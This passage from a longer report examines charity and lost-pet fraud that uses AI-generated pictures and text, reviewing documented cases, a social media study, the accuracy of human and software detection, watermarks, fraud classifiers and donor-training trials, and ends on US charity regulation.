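Scale mostly makes manipulation more frequent. A charity that sends a misleading letter wrongs each reader equally whether it sends a thousand copies or a million, although Akbulut and colleagues point out that small individual harms may add up to a large harm to society. Scale can also make the letters themselves worse if they are all different, because nobody can check a million of them. A charity that sends them anyway does not know which ones mislead their readers, and is careless in much the way Klenk describes.

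## Charity fraud with invented victims

The charity that invented a girl with malaria still spent the money on real clinics. People who commit charity fraud collect money for a cause and keep it, or spend it on something very different from what they told donors. Some of them invent a victim, but many don't.

Someone who sets up a fake charity needs a name, a website and a cause. A logo and a sentence about hungry children may be enough. Impersonators avoid this work by copying a charity people already trust. They can use its photographs, so the children in the appeal may be real even though none of the money reaches them.

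A fraudulent crowdfunding campaign depends much more on the victim it presents. Donors usually give to one person with one problem, so the fraudster has to invent a patient, a widow or an orphan, or pretend to collect for a real person who knows nothing about it. Image generators and language models are probably most useful to this kind of fraudster.

Real, registered charities can also misuse gifts, for instance by spending most of the money on their managers or on the company that telephones donors. This can be hard to distinguish from bad management. Such a charity may have real patients to photograph, so it gains less from inventing one.

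False appeals reach people through all the same channels as real ones. The Gulf bank ADCB's *Donating safely and confidently* warns customers about text messages, sponsored advertisements, fake donation apps, QR codes and phone calls, among others.

### Fraud before generative AI

In March 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and agencies from 38 states and the District of Columbia announced a settlement with the operators of Associated Community Services, a telephone fundraising company. According to the FTC, the company had made 1.3 billion calls to 67 million people, mostly with automated equipment, and collected more than $110 million. It sought donations to help groups such as breast cancer patients, homeless veterans and people whose houses had burned down. The fundraisers kept as much as 90 cents of every dollar, and the charities they represented spent little of the rest on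 those causes.

That is about eight cents per call, so the business made sense only because a call cost almost nothing. Automated dialing had already made it possible to ask millions of people for sympathy without paying for millions of hours of labor. The appeals, as the FTC described them, were for categories of people, so a very large fraud did not need to use one child's name and face.

Inventing a single victim used to take more work. Seneweb's *Two ex-spouses face court for launching online fundraisers for fake leukemia* describes a trial in Bordeaux in September 2025. Prosecutors accused a teacher and her former husband of faking leukemia for five years, with shaved heads, seizures and false medical certificates. The couple had raised more than €80,000 through three online fundraisers. Prosecutors sought twelve-month suspended sentences.

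### Why losses are hard to measure

Many people who give to an invented child will never discover the fraud. Unlike a customer whose phone never arrives, a donor expects nothing in return except perhaps a thank-you message, which a fraudster can easily send. Donors who do discover it may not think a $20 loss is worth an afternoon of dealing with the police, and some are presumably embarrassed.

A rise or fall in reports may not reflect a change in the amount of fraud. More people report fraud when the police ask them to, and fewer will report it if false appeals become too convincing to doubt.

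Official totals also tend to mix charity fraud with other crimes. *Pirates of Charity* (Acharya, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2024) cites an FTC figure of more than $2.7 billion lost to social media scams from 2021 to 2023, but that figure covers scams of every kind and does not show how much went to false charities.

### A search of five social media platforms

Acharya and colleagues searched X, Instagram, Facebook, Telegram and YouTube for fraudulent charity appeals. They used 78 search terms that combined words such as "donate" and "charity" with causes such as cancer, earthquakes and Ukraine. Their three rounds of searches, from March to May 2024, produced 151,966 accounts and 3,053,333 posts.

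Most of these had nothing to do with giving. A search for "donate cancer", for instance, also brought up general posts about cancer. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the posts, which left 37,347 accounts that had posted about donations. They checked the websites, email addresses and phone numbers these accounts gave. They labeled an account fraudulent if it asked for donations and either linked to a website that at least two security services considered dangerous, or used an email address or phone number with a fraud score above 85%. They found 832 such accounts, about 2% of the total.

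The 832 accounts have suspicious contact details, but nobody has proved that each one is a fraud. The researchers also didn't check whether any of the sick children existed. Several tests of their method gave mixed results. Of 100 flagged websites they opened, 47 were gone, 13 led to fake donation pages, and 11 more asked for donations through sign-up or payment forms. The rest were mostly empty. Of 100 accounts they checked, 74 were still active, and 42 of those were visibly asking for donations.

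The researchers also ran 50 email addresses and phone numbers with a known history of abuse through the scoring services, which gave 42 of them a high score. None of another 50, which belonged to the researchers' friends and relatives, scored above zero. This second group was an easy test, because an ordinary person's phone number looks nothing like that of a small charity that sends thousands of emails.

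The method must also have missed many frauds. A fraudster with a new email address and a clean website would have gone undetected, and the search terms were in English. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their filter was deliberately strict. The figure of 832 therefore can't be used to estimate how common charity fraud is on these platforms.

The study is more useful as a description of what suspicious accounts do. The researchers sorted the English posts by theme. The largest group, with 185 accounts, pressed people to give before a deadline. Another 125 accounts asked for money to rescue animals, 87 for disaster relief, 54 for holiday appeals that often featured children and families, and 36 for medical causes. As a profile picture, 29% of the accounts used an organization's logo, 16% a man or a woman, and 10% a pet or something similar. These choices suggest that fraudsters care at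 least as much about looking like an institution as about showing a victim, although a profile picture is not itself an appeal.

On Instagram, 3,619 of the accounts' 4,606 posts were duplicates. Across all five platforms, 43% of the accounts shared an email address, phone number or website with at least one other account, and one group of 42 accounts shared the same link. A language model would let these fraudsters word each post differently, which would make the repetition harder to spot.

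The study's figures for money need even more care. Cryptocurrency addresses connected with the accounts had received about $247 million, but one address received $241 million of that. The 94 addresses other than the two largest had received about $3.1 million, and the researchers could not confirm that all of it came from scams. Through 37 active crowdfunding links, 3,696 people had given more than $252,620, or about $68 each. But 40 of the 77 crowdfunding links led to Patreon, where fans pay artists and video makers every month, so some of this money may have gone to people unconnected to fraud.

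PayPal's records are somewhat stronger evidence. The company matched 1,513 of the email addresses to PayPal accounts and had restricted 26% of those accounts at some point, mainly over identity checks, compliance or risky activity such as unauthorized access. Acharya and colleagues report that PayPal confirmed the flagged accounts were involved in nefarious activities. But about three-quarters had never been restricted, which could mean that PayPal missed them or that their owners had done nothing wrong.

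Acharya and colleagues did not measure how many of the posts used AI. Evidence about AI use comes from individual cases, which police and journalists usually describe in much less detail.

### False orphans in Cambodia

Cambodian authorities warned in July 2025 about appeals with AI-generated pictures of orphans and grieving families, according to Digital Watch's *AI scam targets donors with fake orphan images*. The appeals carried QR codes, so readers could pay within seconds. The police's Anti-Cyber Crime Department named a Facebook account, "Khmer Khmer", which had posted a story about a wife who could not afford a coffin and had advertised false collections near the Thai border.

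In another case, several users shared a picture of a boy holding his little brother, next to one of the boys' mother, who had supposedly died, according to a Phnom Penh Post article listed by Open Development Cambodia. The pictures presented the boys as an identified family with an obvious need. In the Swedish experiments, people offered about as much to a family of children as to a single child, so a fraudster may raise about as much by inventing two orphans as by inventing one.

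The police arrested a man in Siem Reap on suspicion of using AI-generated fake news to ask for money, according to another report listed by Open Development Cambodia. It is unclear whether he was connected to the orphans or to "Khmer Khmer". None of these reports gives how much donors lost.

### Hospital appeals in the United Arab Emirates

The Global Filipino Magazine's *UAE police say AI is being used to manipulate charity appeals* summarizes a Khaleej Times report about posts that spread before Ramadan, when many Muslims give to charity. The posts showed elderly patients in hospital beds and children attached to life-saving equipment. Security officials in the United Arab Emirates said that some of the material was false, and that AI tools could produce the pictures, medical paperwork and an emotional voice recording within minutes.

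Forged documents may be more important than fake photographs. A careful donor who doubts a photograph might ask for a doctor's letter or a hospital bill. If the same software supplies those too, asking for proof makes the donor more likely to believe a false appeal.

Some residents had already sent money to appeals that later proved false, according to Nukta's *UAE authorities warn of AI-powered e-begging scams during Ramadan*. The article reports no other outcomes and doesn't include the sums lost or the names of any suspects.

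Evidence from the Emirates is also hard to interpret. Dubai Police issued a general alert about online begging on February 16, 2026, and Aletihad's *Dubai Police raises online begging alert ahead of Ramadan* (2026) explains that begging online can itself be a crime there. A police count of online beggars could therefore include both a gang with an invented child and a mother asking strangers to pay her real child's hospital bill. The police do think organized groups are involved, as Ali reports in *Don’t fall for online charity scams this Ramadan*, but a large number of arrests would not show how many of the patients were invented.

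### A false fund for firefighters' families in France

The French case began with the real deaths of two firefighters, who were fighting a fire at Mérignac, near Bordeaux airport, in July 2026 (Bordeaux Métropole, *Décès de deux pompiers dans l’incendie de Mérignac*, 2026). Scammers then used AI-generated pictures in an online fundraiser that claimed to support the firefighters' families, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Images Used in Scam Targeting Families of Deceased Firefighters in France*.

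The entry is from the OECD's database of AI incidents. Software wrote the summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as an official OECD view. According to the summary, the campaign caused financial and emotional harm before it was detected and blocked. The summary doesn't include how much money people gave or who blocked the campaign.

Everyone in the region already knew about the deaths, so the scammers in this case did not have to invent a victim. They only needed to link those deaths to their own bank account, and the pictures seemed to do that.

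AI also played a small part in the charity fraud that followed that summer's fires in France. RTL's *Cagnottes frauduleuses, faux pompiers... Comment faire des dons aux sinistrés des incendies* (2026) reports that by July 30, France had recorded more than 14,000 fires and evacuated 220,000 people, and fraudsters had responded with false online fundraisers. Martin's *Incendies : faux pompiers, fausses cagnottes… les escrocs profitent de la catastrophe* (2026) reports that scammers used real photographs of the fires to make such appeals look credible. Because so many real photographs were freely available, scammers had little reason to generate them.

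The scam that people reported most often involved fake firefighters asking for donations, according to Boursorama's *Incendies : comment des escrocs exploitent la détresse des sinistrés* (2026). It did not require a computer. French firefighters traditionally sell calendars door to door, so a uniform on the doorstep does not look strange. The Bordeaux area's fire service had to remind residents that its members never collect emergency cash this way.

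Martin also cites a 25% rise over 48 hours in reports of online scams linked to natural disasters. The figure comes from Cybermalveillance, the French government's help service for victims of online crime. It covers only those two days, during severe fires and heavy press coverage, and includes scams aimed at people who had lost their homes. It cannot show how much money false fundraisers took, let alone how much AI contributed.

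### Pictures of injured lost pets

The best documented cases involve dogs. An owner who posts about a missing dog on social media reveals its picture, its name, where it disappeared and a phone number. Experts in FOX 13's *Florida family warns of AI scam targeting owners of missing pets* explain that scammers use AI to add injuries or medical equipment to the picture. They then send it to the owner and ask for money for urgent treatment.

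Dennis and Michelle Morida of St. Petersburg, Florida, lost a German shepherd puppy called Hazel. That night a caller who said he was from the police told them a car had hit Hazel, and sent a picture of a similar dog in a vet's office with a woman in scrubs behind it. Caplin News' *Scammers use AI photo of missing dog* reports that the couple lost $1,900, but FOX 13's *Florida couple says scammers used AI-generated picture of missing puppy* quotes Dennis Morida as saying he "nearly" lost that amount. FOX 13's other report mentions a case in which the owner's bank flagged the payment before the money moved. This may be the same case, which would explain the difference.

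In March 2026, Bill and Allison Cosens of Deltona, also in Florida, received a similar picture of their beagle mix, Archer, and a demand for $2,746, according to AARP's *Lost-Pet Scams Target Panicked Animal Lovers*. A neighbor helped bring Archer home, and the police were still investigating when FOX 35 Orlando's *AI-generated images used in scam targeting owners of missing dog* was published.

Similar incidents have been reported in at least three US states. *Scammers use AI of lost pets to target heartbroken owners* (Thompson, 2026) reports that King County, Washington, issued a warning about AI-generated pictures of missing pets in July 2026, and the security company Bitdefender describes an alert from the Pennsylvania State Police. Popular Science's *Scammers use AI-generated images of lost dogs to target pet owners* repeats a claim by an animal charity in Fresno, California, that it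 receives about 20 calls a day about similar incidents. That would be more than 7,000 calls a year for one local charity, so the figure probably describes a brief surge.

Strictly speaking, this is not charity fraud, since the scammers invent only the injury and the owners are paying for their own animals. It also provides little evidence about the identifiable victim effect, because someone whose puppy is missing already cares more about that puppy than about stray dogs in general, even without a picture.

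But the cases do show how closely an appeal can be tailored to one person. The software that picked Grace's story for a bereaved mother chose from a list of real patients. Here the fraudster invents a victim for a single reader, using material she has published, at the moment when she is most likely to pay. He also asks for far more than a charity would. One payment of $1,900 equals about 63 gifts of $30, which more than covers the work of making a picture.

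The same scam also works without AI. In AARP's podcast episode *Lost But Not Found*, the scammers pose as animal shelter workers. A family in Brunswick County, North Carolina, lost more than $1,100 while looking for their dog, according to WWAY's *Brunswick County Sheriff's Office warns of scam targeting families with missing pets* (2026), which does not mention AI. *West Valley Animal Services warn of fake vet scam* (Constantino, 2026) describes calls in Utah in which someone tells people that a car has hit their pet and demands money. A picture probably persuades some owners who would have doubted a voice, but nobody has measured how many.

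### What AI changes for a fraudster

The clearest change is that evidence is easier to fake. The couple in Bordeaux had to shave their heads and keep up an act for years in front of people who knew them. A fraudster who invents a patient on Facebook can now produce her face, voice and medical records in one evening, and never has to meet anyone. If one patient fails to attract donations, he can try another the next day.

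It is much less certain that he earns more this way. Finding out would require comparing how much money similar false appeals raise with and without generated pictures. Researchers can't run that experiment on unsuspecting donors, but payment companies might come close if they linked the appeals they shut down to the money each one received.

The cases also give a distorted picture of how often fraudsters use AI. People hear about a false appeal because somebody noticed a strange hand, recognized a stolen photograph or called the police. Appeals for invented children whom nobody doubted go unreported, which makes AI fraud look rarer than it is. But police and victims sometimes call a picture AI-generated without explaining how they know, even though people could put a bandage on a dog with ordinary photo software long before 2022. This makes AI fraud look more common than it is, and there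 is no good way to tell which error is larger.

A fraudster also needs people to see the appeal and somewhere to receive the money, and AI does not solve either problem. An account with years of posts and thousands of followers is harder to make than a picture of an orphan. Half of the accounts that Acharya and colleagues flagged dated from 2018 or earlier, and the researchers suspect that many of these had been taken over from someone else.

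Suppose a fraudster emails a million people about an invented girl and 1 in 5,000 gives $30. He would collect $6,000. If his bank closes the account after the fiftieth gift, he gets at most $1,500, however convincing the girl is. He could use a language model to invent another girl by the next morning, but he would still need a new account to receive donations.

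## Detecting false appeals and preparing donors

Someone who doubts an appeal can check whether AI made the picture or wrote the text. They can also check whether the patient exists, who runs the collection and where the money goes. The two checks often lead to different conclusions. If a charity worker polishes a true story about Grace with a language model, the letter is partly AI-written but honest. The fake firefighters who collected cash on French doorsteps deceived donors without using AI.

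Checking appeals for AI is tempting because software can scan every appeal on a website in seconds, while checking the facts may mean calling a hospital.

### How well people spot generated faces and text

People's ability to detect AI-generated faces ranges from very good to worse than guessing. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) showed 1,664 people a mix of real portraits and ones made by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. The average participant judged 85% correctly. Among people using phones, accuracy fell by about six percentage points for every ten years of age, which is worrying because many regular donors are older.

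*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports a similar test in which 165 people, shown pictures from Midjourney, got 54% right, barely better than chance. Much of the gap between the two results is probably because Pavão generated several versions of each picture and kept the most realistic. A fraudster can do the same, so 54% is the better guide to how well people would detect a careful fraudster's pictures.

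Gilbert (2026) reports in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* that Australian researchers tested how well 125 people could spot AI faces, after removing pictures with obvious flaws. People with average face-recognition ability did only slightly better than chance, but were confident in their answers.

Training helps people spot at least some AI-generated faces. In the University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces*, untrained people with typical abilities recognized just 31% of the fake faces, and five minutes of training improved this significantly. The University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* describes another successful course, which taught people that generated faces tend to be unusually symmetrical, attractive and unemotional. But both teams used faces from StyleGAN, a family of programs that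 predates today's general image generators, so the training may not help with other images, such as a picture of a child in a hospital bed.

People find text about as hard to judge. In *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 504 people assessed pieces of news. They were right about 58% of the time on whether AI had written a piece and 68% of the time on whether the news was fake. The AI-written pieces came from older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and text from newer models may be harder to recognize. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people could not reliably tell AI-written news from human-written news.

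Practice with language models seems to make people much better at spotting AI-written text. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which five people who often used the models for writing judged 300 articles by majority vote and got only one wrong. Few donors have that much practice, and they don't have a panel to vote on each letter.

### Software that detects AI text

Software now detects AI-written text far better than most people do. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models a single document and asked who had written it. Across 36,427 documents, including essays, news stories and peer reviews, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the texts that AI had written entirely. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English. The commercial detector Pangram also caught 97% and flagged none of the human texts.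 One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, though the company gains little from a finding that ordinary language models match its product.

The leading models did less well when a person had supplied the ideas and AI had written or edited the prose, detecting the AI prose in about 80% of these texts. In one set, AI had typically changed only 2% of the words.

Mixed authorship also makes it harder to say what counts as a mistake. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. The detectors rarely labeled these essays AI-written, but the researchers found many more errors when they also counted "mixed" labels as mistakes. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) reports that even Pangram has a high rate of false alarms under some broader definitions of AI text.

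Short posts are a separate problem. Many detectors score each token, a word or part of a word, by how predictable it is, then average the scores. An average of 20 scores varies much more by luck than an average of 200, so short human texts cross the threshold more often. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive a formula for this. If a threshold wrongly flags 1% of human texts that are *n*₀ tokens long, the rate for texts of length *n* is

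1 − Φ(2.33 × √(*n*/*n*₀)),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. At half the original length the rate is 5%, and at a quarter it is 12%. The formula assumes that the average score of human text does not itself change with length.

Janga and Zhan then tested Binoculars, an older detector that anyone can download. They set its threshold so that it flagged 5% of 200-token human texts as AI. At that threshold, it flagged 29% of 10-token human texts and 17% of 50-token ones. The cancer charity posts in Caffier and colleagues' experiments were roughly 50 tokens long. Resetting the threshold for each length brought false alarms back to 5%, but Binoculars then caught only about a fifth of the 50-token AI texts. The models that Desai and colleagues tested are much stronger, so they may do better on short texts, but the documents in that test averaged 751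 words.

### Software that detects generated pictures

Detectors do much worse on pictures that people have used to mislead others. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited pictures that had circulated online and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. Ten specialized detectors caught an average of 28% of the AI pictures and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. The best general-purpose model tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% and wrongly flagged 1.6%.

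Some of that success came from clues outside the picture. Yu and colleagues had 126 of the AI pictures both in their original posts and cropped to the picture alone. Gemini detected 78% of them in the posts and 60% when cropped. Models can also use information about events. Kimi K3 identified a false picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because it had information that the sign had survived. No model has such information about an unknown girl who supposedly needs an operation.

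Ordinary processing makes detection harder still. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) chose real and generated pictures that closely resembled each other, then altered them with compression, blurring, color changes and other processing. They measured how often a detector rated a random generated picture as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would achieve 50%. The best ready-made conventional detector achieved 55%, and one trained on their own collection reached 75%. Even mild processing made detectors less accurate, mainly because they began to flag real photographs. A mother who crops a photograph of her sick son and sends it through a messaging app could therefore make it look more suspicious to a detector.

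### Provenance records and watermarks

While detectors estimate a picture's origin from how it looks, a provenance record states the origin and makes tampering visible. In the C2PA standard, which several camera and software companies support, the camera or program calculates a digital fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can later check the signature and recalculate the fingerprint, which won't match the signed one if somebody has changed the picture without recording the change.

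The record attached to a photograph is easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file with no record, and many apps delete the record when people upload a picture. Most older photographs never had one, so a missing record proves very little. A valid record also doesn't prove that an appeal is true. A fraudster could photograph a stranger's healthy child with a camera that signs its pictures, then claim the child is sick. The record would correctly show when the camera took the picture but not that the claim is false.

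A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content, so it can survive a screenshot. Yu and colleagues describe an investigation that found an invisible watermark in a picture of somebody arriving at a hospital. But a watermark identifies only pictures from generators that add one, and heavy editing can destroy it.

Text watermarks are also harder to detect in short texts. In one common method, the language model secretly divides its vocabulary in half before each word and slightly favors one half. A person would choose favored words about 50% of the time, while the model might do so 60% of the time. If a person wrote 200 words, the chance that 120 or more would be favored words is only about three in 1,000. If they wrote 50 words, the chance that 30 or more would be favored is about one in ten. Any test strict enough to avoid flagging human writing would therefore miss most short appeals.

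A watermark that somebody finds is good evidence that AI made the content. It says nothing about who will receive the money.

### Why AI origin is a poor sign of fraud

The best text detectors catch 97% of fully AI-written appeals and about 80% of those in which a person had the ideas and AI helped with the prose. A lazy fraudster would probably have AI write the whole appeal, and an honest charity worker would probably use it only to help with the prose, so detectors would flag both appeals most of the time. If the fraudster writes the appeal himself and uses stolen photographs, they would flag only the charity's appeal.

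Even a perfect detector of AI-generated pictures would not reliably identify fraudulent appeals. In the Saltways survey, 16.4% of charities used such pictures. If the same share of honest fundraising campaigns did so and one campaign in 1,000 were fraudulent, the detector would flag about 164 honest campaigns for each fraudulent one, assuming every fraudster used AI-generated pictures. If some didn't, the ratio would be higher.

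Some platforms already limit the reach of AI-generated content, whether or not it is deceptive. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that checked every post with more than 500 views on a social network. The detector was 86% accurate on a public collection of realistic pictures. The network showed posts from accounts that published a lot of AI content to fewer new and occasional users, but it exempted popular accounts. This may make feeds more pleasant, but a small charity that illustrates its posts with AI could lose readers, and the policy would not stop a scammer who uses real photographs.

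An image's AI origin matters much more when it contradicts what the appeal claims. A generated picture on a poster about hunger proves little. But if a stranger sends an owner a "photograph" of their missing dog after surgery and the picture turns out to be generated, the owner should not pay, because the stranger has made a false claim about that particular dog.

Yu and colleagues point out the opposite problem, that a genuine photograph can support a false story. Reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online, can expose a stolen photograph by finding the real child's name. It will usually find no match for a newly generated image of a child.

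### Classifiers for fraudulent crowdfunding

Software can also look for fraud directly. In *I call BS*, Perez, Andrews and Machado (2020) built a classifier that checks medical and similar crowdfunding campaigns for fraud as soon as they appear. They started with 733 campaigns: 192 confirmed frauds collected by an investigative journalist, 191 medical campaigns from GoFundMe, and 350 organ transplant campaigns from five platforms.

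Two people read each campaign and rated how likely it was to be fraudulent. They agreed only moderately at first, but agreement improved after they revised their rules. The researchers trained the final classifier on the clearest cases, with equal numbers of fraudulent and honest campaigns.

It used 71 measurements of the text, such as emotional tone, reading difficulty, emojis and word choice, and 501 of the pictures, including the objects and the number of faces they showed. Accuracy was 86% with text alone, at most 67% with pictures alone, and 90% with both.

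Fraudulent campaigns used words such as "money", "help" and "please" more often, while honest ones used "kidney" and "transplant" more often. The difference in transplant words may come from how Perez and colleagues collected the data, since almost half of the campaigns were for transplants and most of the frauds came from the journalist's list. The classifier may therefore have partly learned to recognize campaigns from the transplant collection, which would make it less accurate on other data.

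The classifier's clues also come from fraudulent appeals written before ChatGPT. A language model can give an invented patient the detailed medical story that once suggested honesty. Honest organizers use the same models to rewrite their appeals, so style probably distinguishes honest appeals from fraudulent ones less well now. Perez and colleagues also warn that the classifier could mistake a real patient with little education or poor English for a fraudster.

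The people who labeled the campaigns checked whether donors seemed to know the patient, whether the organizer had run other campaigns, and whether the pictures appeared elsewhere online. The classifier used none of this evidence, partly because a new campaign has no donors yet. Perez and colleagues cite research on 207 frauds on Kickstarter and Indiegogo, which found that fraudulent organizers had spent less time on the platform than honest ones and tended to have no Facebook page for the campaign.

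An organizer's history and donors are harder to fake than a story. Faking forty messages from a patient's colleagues and cousins, for example, requires forty believable accounts. But this evidence builds up slowly, and the organizer may have withdrawn the money before it looks suspicious.

### What a flag is worth

The reliability of a fraud detector's flags depends heavily on how common fraud is. If 100 of 100,000 campaigns were fraudulent, a detector that catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest campaigns would flag 90 fraudulent campaigns and 999 honest ones. Only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

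Perez and colleagues' classifier made more mistakes than this. In tests with equal numbers of both kinds, it caught about 91% of frauds and wrongly flagged about 9% of honest campaigns. The table applies both sets of error rates to 100,000 campaigns:

| Detector | Fraud rate | Frauds flagged | Honest campaigns flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
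| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| Catches 91%, wrongly flags 9% | 1 in 1,000 | 91 | 8,991 | 1% |
| Catches 91%, wrongly flags 9% | 1 in 10 | 9,100 | 8,100 | 53% |

Estimates of the fraud rate differ widely, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. GoFundMe has said that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its campaigns are fraudulent, but it has a commercial reason to report a low number and gave no detailed evidence. Perez and colleagues judged about 10% of their medical sample to be fraudulent. That is only about 19 campaigns, from a sample taken in the order GoFundMe's search engine listed them, and in most cases no court had confirmed the fraud.

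A detector whose flags are right 8% of the time would be much too unreliable to decide which campaigns to freeze. If a platform froze every flagged campaign, it would stop 90 frauds but also cut off 999 honest organizers, some of them with urgent hospital bills.

The same detector is very useful for deciding which campaigns a person should check first. A flagged campaign is about 80 times as likely to be fraudulent as a random one. At 15 minutes each, one employee could check all 1,089 flagged campaigns in about seven weeks, while checking all 100,000 would take 25,000 hours. The employee could ask the organizer which hospital is treating the patient, then call the hospital using a number from its own website. A letter from the organizer would be weaker evidence because AI can forge letters.

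### Teaching donors how language models work

Donors can't run a classifier on every conversation, so in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried to make people more resistant. In their 15-minute tutorial, LLMimic, people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word of a text, copy example answers to questions, and then choose between two answers to earn a higher reward. Along the way, they see how a model can learn to use emotional appeals and tailor its messages.

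In the trial, 141 people did the tutorial and 133 watched a video on the history of AI. Each then talked to one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no particular cause, and one steered people toward a "featured" hotel. This table shows how many did what the chatbot wanted:

| Chatbot | After the video | After LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
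| Charity | 41 of 54 (76%) | 36 of 52 (69%) |
| Malicious request for money | 11 of 34 (32%) | 11 of 42 (26%) |
| Hotel | 27 of 45 (60%) | 21 of 47 (45%) |
| All three | 79 of 133 (59%) | 68 of 141 (48%) |

After adjusting for differences such as education and experience with persuasion, Fan and colleagues estimate that LLMimic reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Odds are the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded, so this does not mean that 42% fewer people were persuaded. The share of people persuaded fell by 11 percentage points. The result is barely statistically significant, and the true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 66%. None of the three tasks showed a significant effect by itself.

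The amounts are more encouraging. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the tutorial gave the charity more ($71.81 versus $62.54) and the malicious chatbot less ($43.18 versus $60.82). If refusals count as zero, the average payment to the charity is about the same with the tutorial ($50) as without it ($47), while the average payment to the malicious chatbot falls from $20 to $11. A good defense would have this effect, protecting people from fraud without making them less generous.

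However, the malicious chatbot's figures come from 11 payers in each group, so two or three unusually large payments could account for the whole difference. Chance could also easily explain the difference for the charity. Participants knew that nobody would take their money, so they could offer $60 without losing any.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to have made people more resistant in general, including to the legitimate charity. It also made people more confident in their knowledge of AI, but those who gained more confidence were not detectably harder to persuade, so it is unclear why the tutorial worked. The malicious chatbot also didn't present a victim, real or invented, and people who refuse to send money when given no reason may still send it to help a sick child.

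### Checklists, warnings and delays

Most advice to donors is a list of things to check. *Wise Giving Wednesday* tells Americans to look for slightly altered account names, to search for the charity in the tax authority's database, and to avoid gift cards, wire transfers and cryptocurrency. Report Fraud's *Charity donation fraud*, from a UK police service, recommends checking the charity register and says that genuine charities need only a bank account number and sort code to set up a regular donation. Neither cites a trial testing its advice.

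The items on such lists protect against different frauds. Checking the register exposes an invented charity, but it does not catch an impersonator who copies a real charity's name and registration number. It also does not help with a GoFundMe campaign for one patient, because a private person can run one without being a charity.

The most useful advice may be to leave the appeal and donate through the charity's official website. Donors then don't have to judge the story or the picture, and their money reaches the real charity even if an impersonator sent the message. Honest charities should lose little, apart from donations from people who give up on the way.

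General warnings are riskier because telling people that many appeals are now AI fakes could make them doubt all appeals equally. In Loth and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more about fake news were somewhat more inclined to suspect AI, but hardly more accurate. In the original Rokia experiments, teaching people about the identifiable victim effect led them to give less to a child in real need. Disclosing that AI wrote an appeal is no better as a fraud warning, since honest charities lose donations when they do so.

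A specific warning, such as "This account is two days old and has no connection to the charity it names", would probably do less damage than a general one because it gives the reader a reason to distrust only that appeal.

A delay before payment gives people time to think. In Loth and colleagues' experiment, people who took more than 34 seconds were right about whether news was fake 74% of the time, compared with 67% for those who answered faster. But nobody made them take longer, so perhaps careful people are both slower and more accurate. If so, forcing everyone to wait would not help. A delay also won't expose a well-made fake unless people use the time to check the appeal.

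If donors wait until the next day to give, some will forget. A crowdfunding platform could avoid this by accepting the gift at once and delaying the transfer to the organizer, though a real patient may need the money that week.

A measure's value depends on how it affects honest appeals, because they receive most of the money. If donors were about to give $1 million and $1 in every $1,000 would go to fraudsters, a warning that reduced all giving by 5% would keep $50 from the fraudsters and $49,950 from honest causes. A delay that stopped half of the fraud would save $500, but it would cost honest causes $999 if it reduced honest gifts by just 0.1%. Donors keep the money they don't give, so a lost gift is not as bad as a theft, but the people it would have helped still go without it. If fraudsters were getting a tenth of the money, the same delay would keep $50,000 from them and cost honest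 causes only $900.

Researchers who test a warning or a delay should therefore count gifts to both true and false appeals. LLMimic's trial came close to doing so, but it was far too small. It had about 50 people in each group and would have needed about 700 to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of charity donors from 76% to 69%.

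## Laws, platform rules and payment checks

A false appeal needs a sender, a message, a way to reach readers and an account to receive the money. Many now use an AI model too. Governments and companies can step in at any of these points, but a safeguard that stops one sender may do nothing about another. Consider three:

- A fraudster abroad invents a girl with malaria, generates a photograph of her and keeps the money.
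- A registered charity uses the same girl and leaves the generated photograph unlabelled, but spends the money on its real clinics.
- A political campaign wants to save a hospital from closure. It tells true stories about real patients, and software picks the patient who most resembles each voter.

### Rules for the sender

About 40 of the 50 US states require charities to register before asking for donations, according to *How to Spot Charity Impersonation Scams*, an article from Give.org. Most of these states make charities disclose their officers, their finances and their contracts with professional fundraisers (First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Charitable Solicitation*). Fraudsters can avoid these checks by not registering. When a charity does register, regulators learn who runs it and how it handles money, but the forms don't cover whether the victim described in an appeal exists.

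There is little evidence on how well state charity oversight works. Urban Institute's *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?* notes that few studies have systematically examined what state charity offices do. When the institute surveyed these offices for a 2016 report, they had about 355 lawyers and staff nationwide, or roughly seven per state. Fundraising abuses were their most common area of enforcement, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Many States Don't Have a Full-Time Charity Regulator, Report Says*. Much of their work never reaches a court, so public records understate it. Offices this small need others to report false appeals, but many charities do not report impersonation attempts.

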